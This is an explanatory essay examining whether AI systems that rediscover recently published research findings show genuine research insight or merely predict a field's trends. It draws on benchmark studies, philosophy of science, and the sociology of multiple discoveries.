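# Whether AI rediscovery of recent findings shows research insight or only follows the field

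## How a rediscovery test works and what a hit could mean

A rediscovery test examines whether an AI system can do research. The tester picks a cutoff date, gives the system only knowledge from before that date, asks it for an idea, and compares the idea with a finding that someone published later. If a judge accepts the idea as a match, it counts as a hit. Most of the systems tested are large language models, which learn from huge collections of text and can draft a plausible research abstract on almost any subject.

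Rediscovery tests are attractive because they are fast. A prospective test uses a question whose answer nobody knows yet, so scoring has to wait until someone runs the experiments. For a finding from last year, the experiments are already done, and a tester can score thousands of proposals without any lab work.

People disagree about what a high score means. It could show insight, the ability to reach sound ideas that the field's existing direction did not make likely. It could also come from trend-following, which means predicting a field's next papers from its habits, people and recent direction, without judging what is true or valuable. Some think such tests reward the wrong thing, since a field will reach its likely next findings without help. The dispute matters for using rediscovery scores to forecast when AI will automate research and how much faster AI itself would then progress.

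### From cutoff to score

Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *PRESCIENCE*, collected about 98,000 AI papers that appeared between October 2023 and September 2025 and built several forecasting tasks on them. In the task they call contribution generation, each trial starts from a target, a real paper from the last twelve months of that span. The target's publication date is the cutoff. Everything older counts as the historical record and everything newer is off limits. The model also has a cutoff of its own, the date at which its training text ends, and ideally that falls before the target too. (For some of the newer models it did not. Ajith and colleagues checked whether the overlap mattered and found little effect on the scores.)

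The model then receives the titles and abstracts of the target's influential references, the earlier papers most central to its contribution. Each target has one to ten of these, about three on average. Some versions also give the model the authors' previous papers, or a search tool that covers the historical record. The model then writes a title and abstract for a new paper, including results that it has to guess because the work has not been done.

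A second language model compares the proposal with the real title and abstract and scores their similarity from 1 to 10 on the LACER scale. The example for a score of 1 is an influential reference with moderate word overlap with the target, so it is related but clearly different work. The example for a 10 is a paraphrase of the target's abstract. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, wrote the examples in between by changing one aspect of the meaning at a time. On 250 similarity rankings by experts, LACER agreed with the experts almost as well as they agreed with each other (rank correlations of 0.53 and 0.57), while the best standard measure of text similarity reached 0.40. The scale has no pass mark, so calling a proposal a hit requires choosing a threshold.

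Other tests give the model fewer hints. *MOOSE-Chem* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used 51 chemistry and materials papers from 2024, most of them from *Nature*, *Science* or their sister journals. Chemistry PhD students split each paper into a background question, one or more "inspirations" (earlier knowledge that nobody had connected to the question) and the resulting hypothesis. The system received the background and up to 3,000 papers, and had to find the inspirations itself before it could combine them. Ajith and colleagues' test skips this search by giving the model the influential references. Because even a bare question can reveal too much, Yang and colleagues also wrote a stricter version of each background.

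Scores can also be too high for mundane reasons. If the finding was in the training text, the system can recall it, which is why Yang and colleagues tested a model whose training data stopped in December 2023 on papers that went online in 2024. A lenient judge may accept a proposal that shares little more than the target's topic. And a system that generates hundreds of candidates will sometimes come close to the target by luck, especially if the tester counts only the closest one.

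### One trial, read two ways

Ajith and colleagues print one trial with both proposals side by side. The target paper is *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 26 September 2025). Models tend to answer a question even when the passage they are given doesn't contain the answer, and Lavi, Milo and Geva wanted to detect such questions.

Their method uses activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word). Lavi and colleagues averaged the activations over unanswerable questions and subtracted the average over answerable ones. The difference is a direction in the space of activations, pointing from "answerable" towards "unanswerable". They computed a candidate direction for every layer and for several positions in the text, added each one to the activations while the model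 was running, and kept the one that most raised the odds of the reply "unanswerable". To score a new question, they take the dot product of its activations with the chosen direction (scaled to length one), and they count the question as unanswerable if the score is above a threshold.

When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the direction did slightly worse than an ordinary trained classifier. On one of the two models tested, it caught 83.6% of unanswerable questions, and the classifier caught 87%. On unfamiliar datasets, the classifier's catch rate fell by an average of 30.2%, while the direction's fell by only 7.4%. The classifier still had the better overall accuracy score on a fourth dataset, MuSiQue. Adding the direction strongly enough made the model decline to answer in 96% of cases.

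Two of the six earlier papers supplied in the trial together contained most of this. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) trained a simple linear classifier on 800 examples and found that it could detect from a model's activations whether a question was answerable, even when the model made up an answer. They also erased that part of the activations to see whether the model's behaviour depended on it. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied a related concept and found that models represent the truth of a statement along a linear direction. They introduced a difference-of-averages method for locating that direction and supported the result with causal evidence. A good part of the 2025 paper follows from replacing "true" with "answerable" in Marks and Tegmark's work, and Lavi and colleagues credit both earlier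 papers.

GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model with training text up to 1 October 2023, proposed a "unified framework" that would sort questions into answerable, unanswerable and based on a false assumption, and then correct the false assumptions. The proposal mentioned in passing how models represent truth, but it did not suggest looking for a direction in their activations. It scored 4. An agent built on GPT-5, with training text up to 30 September 2024 and a tool for searching the historical record, proposed "Answerability Directions". It suggested that models represent answerability in a roughly linear way, that simple probes can read this representation, and that pushing activations along the direction turns made-up answers into refusals. This proposal scored 9, compared with the agent's average of 5.86 across the whole test.

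There is reason to be unimpressed, because the proposal repeats older findings and misses what was new in the 2025 paper by Lavi and colleagues. The agent's abstract places the signal in "the first decoded token", as the abstract by Slobodkin and colleagues already had. The proposal doesn't mention choosing a direction by its effect on the model's replies. It also says that simple probes transfer well across datasets, which Slobodkin and colleagues had already reported, whereas Lavi and colleagues found that a trained classifier often transferred badly and that their direction usually did better. Missing what was new in 2025 lowered the proposal's score by one point at most.

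On the other hand, GPT-4o had the same six papers and did not rediscover the finding. Six papers can be combined in many ways, and the agent picked one that turned out to work. Its guesses about the results were also broadly right. This would be impressive in a graduate student who did it regularly.

But the gap between the two models is weaker evidence than it looks. The agent could search the literature and GPT-4o could not. Both key papers date from October 2023, just after GPT-4o's training text ended, so GPT-4o probably had only the abstracts in its input, while GPT-5 may well have been trained on the full text. The six input papers also came from the target's own reference list. A researcher at the time would have had to choose them from the whole literature, without knowing whether combining them would lead to anything good. As long as the targets are this close to their inputs, more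 trials of this kind would not settle which interpretation is right.

### The adjacent possible

Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, calls what lies this close the adjacent possible. In *Molecular autonomous agents*, Kauffman (2003) imagines a box with 1,000 kinds of organic molecule, which he calls the actual. When they react, some of the products will be kinds that the box did not contain before. The adjacent possible is the set of new kinds that a single reaction step can produce. *The Nonergodic Universe*, a chapter of Kauffman's 2000 book *Investigations*, adds that once some of those molecules exist, they join the actual, and the larger set has a new adjacent possible. If we treat findings as molecules and a research step as a reaction, the answerability direction was in the adjacent possible of the six papers.

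Only a tiny fraction of what is possible ever happens. Kauffman gives the example of proteins 200 amino acids long. There are about 10^260 of them, but he estimates that the universe has had time for at most 10^193 molecular encounters, so almost none of them can ever have existed. Scientists, too, have pursued only some of the possible ideas. A rediscovery test scores proposals against the ideas they happened to pursue, so it gives no credit for a similar, equally good idea that nobody took up.

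Kauffman also suspects, without claiming to know, that nobody can list the possibilities in advance, because the concepts needed to describe them don't exist yet. In *The Adjacent Possible*, a talk for the website Edge, Kauffman (2003) extends the point to technology, noting that the Romans had machines for throwing heavy rocks but no concept of a cruise missile. One-step findings are easier to forecast because the concepts they need are already in use.

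Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013) turned this picture into a mathematical model in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*. The model starts with an urn of N₀ balls, each a different colour. At each step, one draws a ball at random, records its colour, and returns it with ρ extra copies. The copies represent reinforcement, in which people are more likely to use what they have used before. If the colour has never been drawn before, one also adds ν + 1 balls in colours new to the urn. This represents triggering, in which one novelty makes others available. The undrawn colours in the urn represent the adjacent possible, and the recorded sequence represents history.

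In an example that starts with one red and one blue ball, with ρ = 2 and ν = 1, each draw adds two copies and each novelty adds two new colours.

| Draw | Colour | New? | Urn afterwards | Undrawn colours | Chance that the next draw is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | yes | 3 red, 1 blue, 1 green, 1 yellow | 3 | 3/6 = 50% |
| 2 | red | no | 5 red, 1 blue, 1 green, 1 yellow | 3 | 3/8 = 38% |
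| 3 | green | yes | 5 red, 3 green, 1 blue, 1 yellow, 1 white, 1 black | 4 | 4/12 = 33% |

Green was not in the urn at the start and became available only because someone drew red. The number of undrawn colours grows, but their share of the urn shrinks because copies of colours already drawn are added faster.

The general rule comes from the same way of counting balls. After t draws that have turned up D different colours, the urn holds N₀ + (ν + 1)D + ρt balls, of which N₀ + νD are in undrawn colours. The chance of a novelty is the second number divided by the first. If reinforcement is stronger than triggering (ρ greater than ν), then after many draws D is small compared with t, and the chance is roughly (ν/ρ) × (D/t). D therefore follows a power law, growing as t^(ν/ρ). In the example the exponent is 1/2, so twice as many novelties take four times as many draws. If triggering is stronger,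 novelties arrive at a steady rate, and if the two are equal, D grows as t/log t. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017), a later paper on the model, contrasts it with an older urn by Hoppe that has no triggering. New colours appear in Hoppe's urn but never bring others with them, and D grows only as the logarithm of t.

Tria and colleagues found such power laws in records of everyday novelty, with exponents from 0.45 for new words in books to 0.78 for new tags on a bookmarking site. None of their data concern scientific findings, so the urn model is an analogy for research.

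Another of their results bears on trend-following. In the Wikipedia and music-listening data, events on related topics clustered in time far more than in a shuffled version of the same record. To reproduce this, they gave full weight to balls related to the last draw and a lower weight, η, to all the others. In the urn above, after green comes up, yellow, white and black are related to it and blue is not. With all weights equal, the next novelty has a 3 in 4 chance of being one of those three. With η at 0.3, a value they used in simulations, the chance rises to 10 in 11, so a forecaster who knew only the last draw would do quite well by predicting that the next novelty will be related to it.

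### Tried, works, published

In the urn every draw succeeds. Tria and colleagues put the making of new ideas in a black box, and there is no such thing as a ball that turns out to be false. Research is less obliging. A finding appears in the record only if someone tries the idea, it works, and someone publishes it:

P(in the record) = P(tried) × P(works, if tried) × P(published, if it works)

A hit may come from predicting that researchers would try an idea, that it would work, or that the result would be published. Whether researchers try an idea depends mostly on what is happening in the field, such as which tools are fashionable, which dataset has just come out, and what a given lab did last year. Multiples, findings that two or more teams make independently, suggest that the chance of someone trying a given idea can be high. Whether the idea works depends on facts about the world. Publication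 depends on reviewers and editors, and on whether the people with the result want it known.

A count of hits doesn't show whether a forecaster understands the science or only the field's habits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that idea A is fashionable and has a 0.5 chance of being tried but only a 0.2 chance of working, while idea B has a 0.1 chance of being tried and a 0.9 chance of working. If an idea that is tried and works has a 0.9 chance of being published, the overall probability of publication is 0.09 for A and 0.081 for B. A forecaster who understands only the field's habits would bet on A, and one who understands only the science would bet on B. Over many such bets, they would score almost the same.

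All three factors were probably high in the answerability trial, so predicting any one of them came close to predicting the paper. Researchers had already found linear directions for sentiment, refusal and truthfulness, as Lavi and colleagues note, and answerability was a natural next one to try. Slobodkin and colleagues had removed most of the doubt about whether it would work. Researchers also tend to write up a positive result on four standard benchmarks.

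The way testers pick targets makes the factors even harder to separate. Every target comes from a paper, so it is an idea that someone tried, that worked well enough, and that was made public. Ideas that people tried and dropped never appear. A model that is good at predicting which ideas will fail therefore gets credit for it only indirectly, by not proposing them. To measure that ability directly, a tester would need a set of ideas that had all been tried, with different outcomes, so that the first factor is the same for every idea.

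## The objection that a hit only shows where the field was heading

Critics of rediscovery tests suspect that a hit mostly reflects whether researchers were going to try an idea anyway. A system could predict that from the literature without understanding why the idea is good. Even if the system does understand, researchers would have made the finding without it, so the hit doesn't show that the system can add anything to science.

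The most detailed version of this objection is in *Automating Pursuitworthiness* (2026), by the philosopher of science Khosrowi. Khosrowi criticises the habit of judging AI systems that forecast discoveries or recommend research ideas by how well they predict existing papers. These systems help choose research goals, whereas a system like AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, works towards a goal that people have chosen. Khosrowi thinks predicting the past is a poor test of how well a system helps choose goals.

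### Discoveries with and without machines

Khosrowi considers all discoveries that are possible in principle and assumes, for the sake of argument, that everyone agrees which are worth pursuing. M is the set of discoveries that people can reach with the help of AI systems, and H is the set they can reach without them. The sets overlap, but M also includes discoveries that people couldn't or wouldn't make unaided, and H includes some that people would make on their own but not with AI, perhaps because the systems can't conceive of them.

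Using such a system can then change research in five ways.

| Effect | Where the discovery lies | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | M and H | Researchers reach it sooner |
| Expansion | M only, worth pursuing | Researchers take up a good idea they would have missed |
| Misdirection | M only, not worth pursuing | Researchers waste effort that they would have spent elsewhere |
| Foreclosure | H only, worth pursuing | Researchers drop a good idea they would have pursued |
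| Prevention | H only, not worth pursuing | Researchers avoid a dead end |

(Khosrowi's text puts prevention in M, but by the paper's own definitions it belongs in H.)

In a rediscovery test, every target is a finding that people made without the system's help, so every target is in H. A hit is a target that the system also proposes, so it is in M too. Because every hit lies in this overlap, hits can support only one of the five effects, acceleration. Testing for expansion would require trying ideas that nobody else was going to try, and testing for foreclosure would require tracking what researchers give up when they start following the system's advice.

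Acceleration can be valuable, and it might be the main concern of someone forecasting how fast a field will move. But a hit is weaker evidence even of acceleration than it seems. The two papers that contained most of the answerability direction came out in October 2023, and the answerability paper came out in September 2025. A system that had proposed the work straight away might have saved nearly two years. The trial doesn't show that a system would have proposed it that early, because the trial's cutoff was the day the answerability paper appeared.

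### Likely to be done, or worth doing

Khosrowi also distinguishes what a tester can observe from what we want to know, which is whether the idea deserved the effort. A tester can observe whether two concepts appear together in a later paper, how often people cite it, or how surprising experts say it is.

Whether a paper will connect a material A with a property B for the first time next year depends partly on the science, such as whether A having property B is conceivable under current theory. It also depends on funding, how visible the work on A and B is, how much influence interested researchers have over their field's agenda, and whether the people who know about A talk to the people who know about B. A system that predicts such connections well has to learn all of this. It should predict no connection if the two groups never talk, even if the connection would be well worth studying.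 If A and B are the specialities of two well-connected institutes, it should predict a joint paper, whether or not there is much to find.

A research idea that is likely to be pursued isn't necessarily worth pursuing. Khosrowi calls inferring worth from likelihood a "naturalistic fallacy trap", and says Mario Krenn and colleagues fall into it in a 2023 paper that imagines a program able to "predict and suggest" research ideas. It is just as wrong to infer that an idea is good merely because nobody would otherwise pursue it, so methods that search for overlooked ideas also need an independent standard of worth.

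The force of this objection depends on how well science chooses its projects. If funders and reviewers are good judges, the field's next steps are mostly worthwhile, and predicting them is a fair proxy for judging value. Khosrowi doubts that they are, citing publication bias, hype and abuses of peer review. Human researchers also chase money and fashion, but Khosrowi argues that automation spreads these faults much more widely, since a whole field may consult the same few systems. That is a good reason to worry about deploying them, but it has little bearing on what a hit shows, because a researcher who follows fashion can still be competent.

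### When researchers read the forecasts

A forecast can change what it forecasts, an effect that Khosrowi and others call performativity. If an economic model predicts that a bank will run short of cash, customers may withdraw their money and make the prediction come true. If an epidemic model predicts many deaths, people may stay at home and make the prediction false.

Publishing a forecast of research could help it come true or make it fail. Suppose a system publishes a list of 100 findings it expects next year, and 40 appear. Perhaps all 40 would have appeared anyway. Perhaps only 20 would have, and the other 20 exist because heads of laboratories read the list and funded what was on it. The score is 40% in both cases, but in the second, part of it measures the system's influence, whether or not the extra 20 findings were worth the money. A good forecaster could also get a bad score, because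 researchers who fear competition may avoid working on what is listed.

To separate these effects, one needs to know what researchers would have done without the forecast. Khosrowi says this would take careful experiments. One could, for example, publish a random half of the predictions, keep the other half secret, and compare how often each half comes true.

Tests on past papers mostly avoid this problem, since nobody in 2024 could read a proposal that a system made in 2026. These tests may not avoid it for much longer. Once researchers take ideas from chatbots, some target papers will contain those ideas, and a closely related model may get a hit by suggesting them again.

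### Known questions and new ones

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, reached a similar worry from personal experience. In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), he describes having been a straight-A student who could see where a professor was going and guess the exam questions in advance. When he started a PhD, he turned out to be a mediocre researcher, unable to invent much that wasn't already in a book. Guessing exam questions is much like following a field's trends, and in Wolf's case that skill did not carry over to research.

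Wolf wrote the essay in reply to a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could compress a century of science into five to ten years. Wolf instead expected "yes-men on servers", systems that fill gaps between things people already know. In Wolf's view, breakthroughs come from asking a question that nobody had thought of or dared to ask. Copernicus proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun when every authority held that the Sun goes round the Earth. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using CRISPR, which biologists knew as a bacterial immune system, to edit genes.

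Wolf applies the standard strictly. In Wolf's view, Move 37, the celebrated move that the program AlphaGo played against a human champion, was only an excellent solution to a problem within the existing rules of Go, and the equivalent of a breakthrough would be inventing Go. Wolf was still making this comparison three months later, when Fortune (2025) covered the argument. Wolf also expected that AI would fairly soon produce a proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, but said that this wouldn't qualify either.

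Rediscovery tests differ in how much of the question they reveal. Yang and colleagues gave their system a background question written by chemistry students who already had the answer. Ajith and colleagues gave theirs no question, but they did give it a short list of the right papers to read, which comes close to one. Wolf's complaint therefore applies to both tests, and more strongly to the chemistry test.

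The objection matters less if science mostly needs answers to known questions. Wolf thinks it doesn't, arguing that paradigm shifts happen perhaps once or twice a year and account for most progress, and that the rest is "mostly noise". Wolf gives no data for this, and data would be hard to collect. But if Wolf is right, we can learn almost nothing about the ability to produce paradigm shifts from an average over ordinary papers, since a year's worth of targets from one field will probably include none.

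Wolf still sees a use for rediscovery tests, but with a much harder target. In a postscript, Wolf suggests testing a model on a recent discovery that it shouldn't know about, "a modern equivalent of special relativity", to see whether it starts asking the right questions.

Ross King led the building of Adam, a robot that formed and tested its own hypotheses about yeast genes. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) writes that rediscovering a known law or hypothesis can help to establish a system's competence but "does not establish scientific creativity". This sounds like Wolf's claim, but King's worry is that the answer may have been in the training data, in the literature or in the design of the test. A date cutoff reduces that risk, so King ranks tests with one above plain rediscovery, and tests on unsolved problems highest. King also says that recombining existing facts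 can be creative if it changes what people can predict, explain or do. Passing a leak-proof test would answer most of King's objection but hardly any of Wolf's.

### Combining ideas and changing the space

In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the philosopher Margaret Boden (2009) distinguishes three ways of having a new idea, which helps clarify what Wolf and King disagree about. One can combine familiar ideas that people had not linked before, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. One can explore a conceptual space, an accepted style of thinking with its own (often unstated) rules, and find ideas in it that nobody had found. Or one can transform the space by changing one of its rules. If chemists assume that organic molecules are open strings of carbon atoms, they cannot arrive at benzene's ring by exploring. Friedrich von Kekulé had to drop that assumption, and doing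 so opened up aromatic chemistry.

Wolf wants transformation, meaning discoveries that change a field's rules. The answerability direction was a combination of existing ideas, and nearly everything in the adjacent possible will be either a combination or an exploration within the existing rules, because a single step from existing knowledge rarely changes them. Rediscovering such findings doesn't show whether a system could have made Kekulé's discovery.

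But Boden's account also partly counts against the critics. By Boden's estimate, the vast majority of what creative scientists do is exploration, and even Crick and Watson spent most of their time that way. If exploration doesn't count as insight, hardly any scientist shows insight in a normal year. The boundary between exploration and transformation is also blurred, since any change of rule, however trivial, makes something possible that wasn't before. As for combination, Boden says a computer can produce new combinations endlessly, but the difficulty is in throwing out the worthless ones. In 2009 Boden thought this made combination the hardest of the three kinds of creativity for AI. A system that picks the one fruitful combination out of thousands has therefore done something difficult, even if the field was about to do it too.

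Boden separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history, and treats the first kind as the one that needs explaining. If creativity only requires the first kind of novelty, a rediscovery can be creative, provided the system worked it out rather than remembered it.

### Sound ideas that count as misses

Boden mentions Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician whose colleagues reviled him for saying that doctors could prevent childbed fever by washing their hands. A test that scored medical proposals by what most doctors went on to do would have marked his proposal wrong.

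Every rediscovery test has this asymmetry. The score depends on whether the field published the idea, and soundness comes in only through its effect on what gets into print:

| | The field published it in time | The field did not |
|---|---|---|
| The idea is sound | Hit | Miss |
| The idea is unsound | Hit | Miss |

An unsound idea can count as a hit if it matches a paper whose result later turns out to be wrong, and a sound idea can easily count as a miss. In the earlier invented example, idea B had a 0.9 chance of working but only a 0.081 chance of publication, mainly because researchers were unlikely to try it. If a system proposed 100 ideas like B, about 90 would work, but only about 8 would be hits (100 × 0.081). The other 82 or so sound ideas would count as misses, even though they would matter most for expansion in Khosrowi's sense.

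People who build these tests acknowledge the objection. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 52 machine-learning topics at 12 monthly cutoffs. Each time, they gave a model the recent papers on a topic, asked for five ideas, and compared these with papers from roughly the next four months. A judge model checked whether any of the ten later papers most similar to an idea had the same problem and method and carried out at least part of the core idea. Li and colleagues point out that an unmatched idea may turn up later or outside their collection, and that a matched one may be a routine continuation of existing work. They also say that the score does not measure scientific value.

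Their results also show that vaguer ideas can score better. When another model rated a sample of ideas for breadth without seeing the later papers, the narrowest group had matches 20.5% of the time and the broadest 40.6%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, got at least one match in 94.9% of trials, against 75.6% for OpenAI's much more capable GPT-4.1, when both worked from a summary of recent papers. Qwen's ideas were also clearly broader. Breadth may not explain the whole gap, because a stricter matching rule only reduced it from 19 to 16 percentage points, and Li and colleagues decline to say how much it explains. But a broad idea gives a researcher less to work with, so it is odd for a measure of research ability to score it higher.

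### How much the objection proves

People who raise this objection may mean that hits are weak evidence of insight, that they are no evidence at all, or that systems trained on hits will become conventional. One can accept any of these claims without the others.

The two claims about evidence come down to a ratio. Suppose we are unsure whether a system has insight or only follows trends. After a hit,

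new odds of insight = old odds × P(hit, if it has insight) / P(hit, if it only follows trends)

If hits are no evidence of insight, the ratio of an insightful system's hit rate to a trend-follower's is 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insightful system hits 30% of ordinary targets and a trend-follower hits 25%. The ratio is then 1.2, and a hit raises the probability that a system is insightful from 50% to about 55%. On a target that the field's direction made very unlikely, the rates might be 10% and 1%, and a hit would raise that probability from 50% to about 91%.

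Khosrowi's argument and the scoring asymmetry establish that hits on ordinary targets are weak evidence. Money, visibility and contacts give a trend-follower plenty of information for predicting where the field will go, while an insightful system loses credit for every sound idea the field ignores. If it proposes enough of those, its score could fall below the trend-follower's, and the ratio would drop below 1. Thousands of trials can measure a system's score precisely at 30%, but they can't show whether a good trend-follower would have scored 25% or 30%. That requires measuring how well trend-following alone can score.

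The arguments do not fully support the claim that hits are no evidence of insight. The claim may hold for a target that the field was bound to reach and whose result nobody doubted, and the answerability direction was close to that. But it cannot hold for every target, because Khosrowi's set H contains everything that people discover without machines, including surprising discoveries such as Kekulé's ring. If a system had proposed the ring from earlier chemistry, without having seen the answer, it would have scored a hit in the overlap, and nobody would call that trend-following. So even if hits support only acceleration, some could still show insight.

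None of these critics defends the stronger claim that a hit shows only where the field was heading. Khosrowi allows that a system that predicts past discoveries may have learned facts about the world, such as which materials have a useful property, as well as facts about researchers. King accepts rediscovery as a sign of competence, and Wolf would be interested in a hit on a hard enough target.

To see the argument for the claim about training, suppose that after two given papers the field has a 30% chance of doing the obvious next thing and a 1% chance of trying something strange but sound. If a system is rewarded for matching what the field did, it does best by proposing the obvious thing every time. The soundness of the strange idea affects the reward only by affecting the 1% chance that the field tries it.

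*GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model in roughly this way. It gave the model summaries of two papers and asked for the main idea of a later paper that built on both. The training used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a high score, and the score was similarity to the real idea. Where several later papers built on the same pair, *GIANTS* kept the idea from the most cited one, so popularity also influenced the reward. On papers published after the training period, the trained model's similarity scores were about a third higher than those of Gemini 3 Pro, a far larger model from Google. The gain carried over to fields like physics and economics, although all the training papers were about language processing.

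He-Yueya and colleagues say that the trained model keeps to a "narrower scope" than the original, which raises the question of whether training made it more conventional. In one of their examples, the original model claimed that a change to a language model's attention mechanism could extend its reasoning in ways that reinforcement learning cannot. The trained model suggested only that the change might affect how well reinforcement learning works. He-Yueya and colleagues prefer the modest version because nothing in the two papers supported the bold one, so little was lost by dropping it. Human raters also found the trained model's ideas clearer. But we can't tell from similarity and clarity whether the model now proposes fewer kinds of idea, or whether it has stopped proposing strange ones that are sound. He-Yueya and colleagues suggest that future measures should put novelty ahead of similarity.

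Rewarding impact instead of similarity may not avoid the problem. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) describes a model trained with a reward based on the impact of past research. Judges more often rated its ideas as impactful. But past impact also depends on who was visible and well funded, so such a reward can carry the same biases.

There is better evidence that models are already alike, whatever the cause. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading models from four providers for new hypotheses that would extend about 100 recent papers in materials science and biology. On the materials papers, answers from different providers had an average similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.72 for repeated answers from the same model. Asking ten models instead of asking one model ten times raised the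 effective number of distinct hypotheses only from 2.9 to 3.6.

Bisht and colleagues attribute models' conventionality to the published literature, from which models learn a field's consensus, and to later training that steers them towards answers people like. If they are right, models would be fairly conventional even without being trained to rediscover findings, and the open question is how much more conventional that training would make them. Answering it would require training two copies of the same model, rewarding one for matching published ideas and the other for ideas that worked when someone tried them, and then comparing how varied and how sound their proposals were.

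## The reply that anticipating real findings takes research ability

A defender of rediscovery tests can accept that most hits are only one step beyond existing knowledge and that researchers would have made many of the findings anyway. The same is true of most human discoveries, and nobody concludes from this that scientists lack research ability. The defender can add that a later finding has held up in an experiment or a proof, unlike an idea that merely sounds new. Matching the detailed mechanism of a finding is also much harder than matching its topic.

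### Scientists who find what others find

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Famous examples of such multiples include calculus, invented by both Newton and Leibniz, natural selection, which Darwin and Wallace both arrived at, and the telephone, which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied to patent at almost the same time. In *Social change with respect to culture and original nature*, Ogburn (1923) compared the growth of culture to compound interest, because each invention adds to the stock of knowledge and a larger stock makes inventions more frequent.

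According to the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge, critics attacked the 1922 list for being imprecise about what makes two discoveries the same. Anyone deciding what counts as a hit in a rediscovery test faces the same problem.

The sociologist Robert Merton later collected 264 multiples. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote that they suggest discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers attend to the problem. In a 1961 paper quoted in the University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", so it is the ones made only once that need explaining. Henry Cavendish, for example, left many discoveries unpublished, and other scientists later made them independently.

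Merton thought this still left room for genius and showed what genius is. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), an essay on why famous scientists get more than their share of credit, he reported that the physicist Lord Kelvin had a part in at least 32 multiples, and that it took 30 other people to contribute what Kelvin had contributed alone. On his account, other scientists would eventually have made each of a genius's discoveries, but it would have taken many people to make them all.

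Kelvin's record is a problem for critics of rediscovery tests. Other people also reached all 32 findings, so the field could have reached them without him, which in Khosrowi's terms means they were in H. If that made them no evidence of ability, we would have to ignore much of what made Kelvin exceptional. Similarly, a system that regularly anticipated findings in dozens of unrelated areas would be doing something no single researcher can do, even if each idea could have come from one researcher or another.

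Famous scientists take part in more multiples, and there is some evidence that this is not only because they publish more. In 1966, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists and asked whether anyone had ever beaten them to a result. According to Clancy's research review, *How common is independent discovery?*, the more highly cited scientists were more likely to say yes, even after Hagstrom allowed for how many papers they had published.

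Simultaneous discoveries can also be deep. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) includes Cook's theorem among them. This theorem began the theory of NP-completeness by showing that a fast method for one kind of logic puzzle would give fast methods for a huge range of other problems. Stephen Cook proved it in Toronto, and people still credit him with insight even though Leonid Levin found it independently in Moscow.

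Critics can reply that Kelvin, Cook and Levin did more than propose ideas. A multiple is a finished discovery, backed by a proof or an experiment, whereas a hit in Ajith and colleagues' test is an abstract with guessed results. Great scientists also choose their own problems. Merton drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with American Nobel laureates, nearly all of whom stressed their taste in problems as well as their skill at solving them. One had learned in a European laboratory that an unimportant experiment is just as difficult as an important one, and often more so. A test that supplies the question, or the right papers to read, leaves out much of the skill of choosing problems.

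Kelvin's record shows that a scientist of great ability can have many ideas that other people also have, but it doesn't follow that matching many findings takes great ability. A system might match them without having the abilities that Kelvin used in his work.

### When nobody makes the discovery

Merton himself saw a gap in the case for inevitability. Historians know who made a discovery, but they usually don't know how many people worked on the same problem and failed. He therefore warned against trying to avoid duplication by funding only one or two groups per problem, because with so few people trying, the discovery might become "anything but inevitable".

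The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, building on a suggestion by the historian Derek de Solla Price, argued that chance could explain multiples without any inevitability. Suppose that 200 researchers could each make a certain finding this year, and that each has a 0.5% chance of doing so, independently of the others. On average, one of them will make it (200 × 0.005 = 1), but some years two or three will, and in others nobody will. When many people each have a small chance of success, the number who succeed follows a Poisson distribution. If μ is the average number of independent discoveries in the period, then

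P(exactly k discoveries) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

The chance that nobody makes the finding is e^(−μ), and the chance that exactly one person or team makes it is μe^(−μ). A multiple requires at least two. Among the findings that anyone makes, the share of multiples is therefore

(1 − e^(−μ) − μe^(−μ)) / (1 − e^(−μ))

| Average number of discoveries (μ) | Nobody finds it | One finds it | Two or more find it | Multiples as a share of findings made |
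|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 74% | 22% | 4% | 14% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

At μ = 1, multiples are very common, yet researchers still miss 37% of the possible findings. If a funder cut the number of researchers from 200 to 60, μ would fall to 0.3 and the chance of missing a given finding would double to 74%, which is the danger Merton had in mind.

The case for the chance account depends on how many multiples have two discoverers, how many have three, and so on. Of Merton's 264 cases, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four. With μ = 1, the model predicts about 60 triplets and 15 quadruplets for 179 pairs, which is quite close. If discoveries were nearly inevitable, with μ = 3, triplets should be as common as pairs.

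The model with μ = 1 does not fit perfectly, since it predicts fewer than one case with six discoverers and Merton's list has eight. Probably μ varies a lot, because a few famous problems attract far more people than the rest. Historians may also have overlooked some of the third and fourth discoverers, in which case the true μ was higher than it looks. But the model shows that a long list of multiples is compatible with a large number of missed findings.

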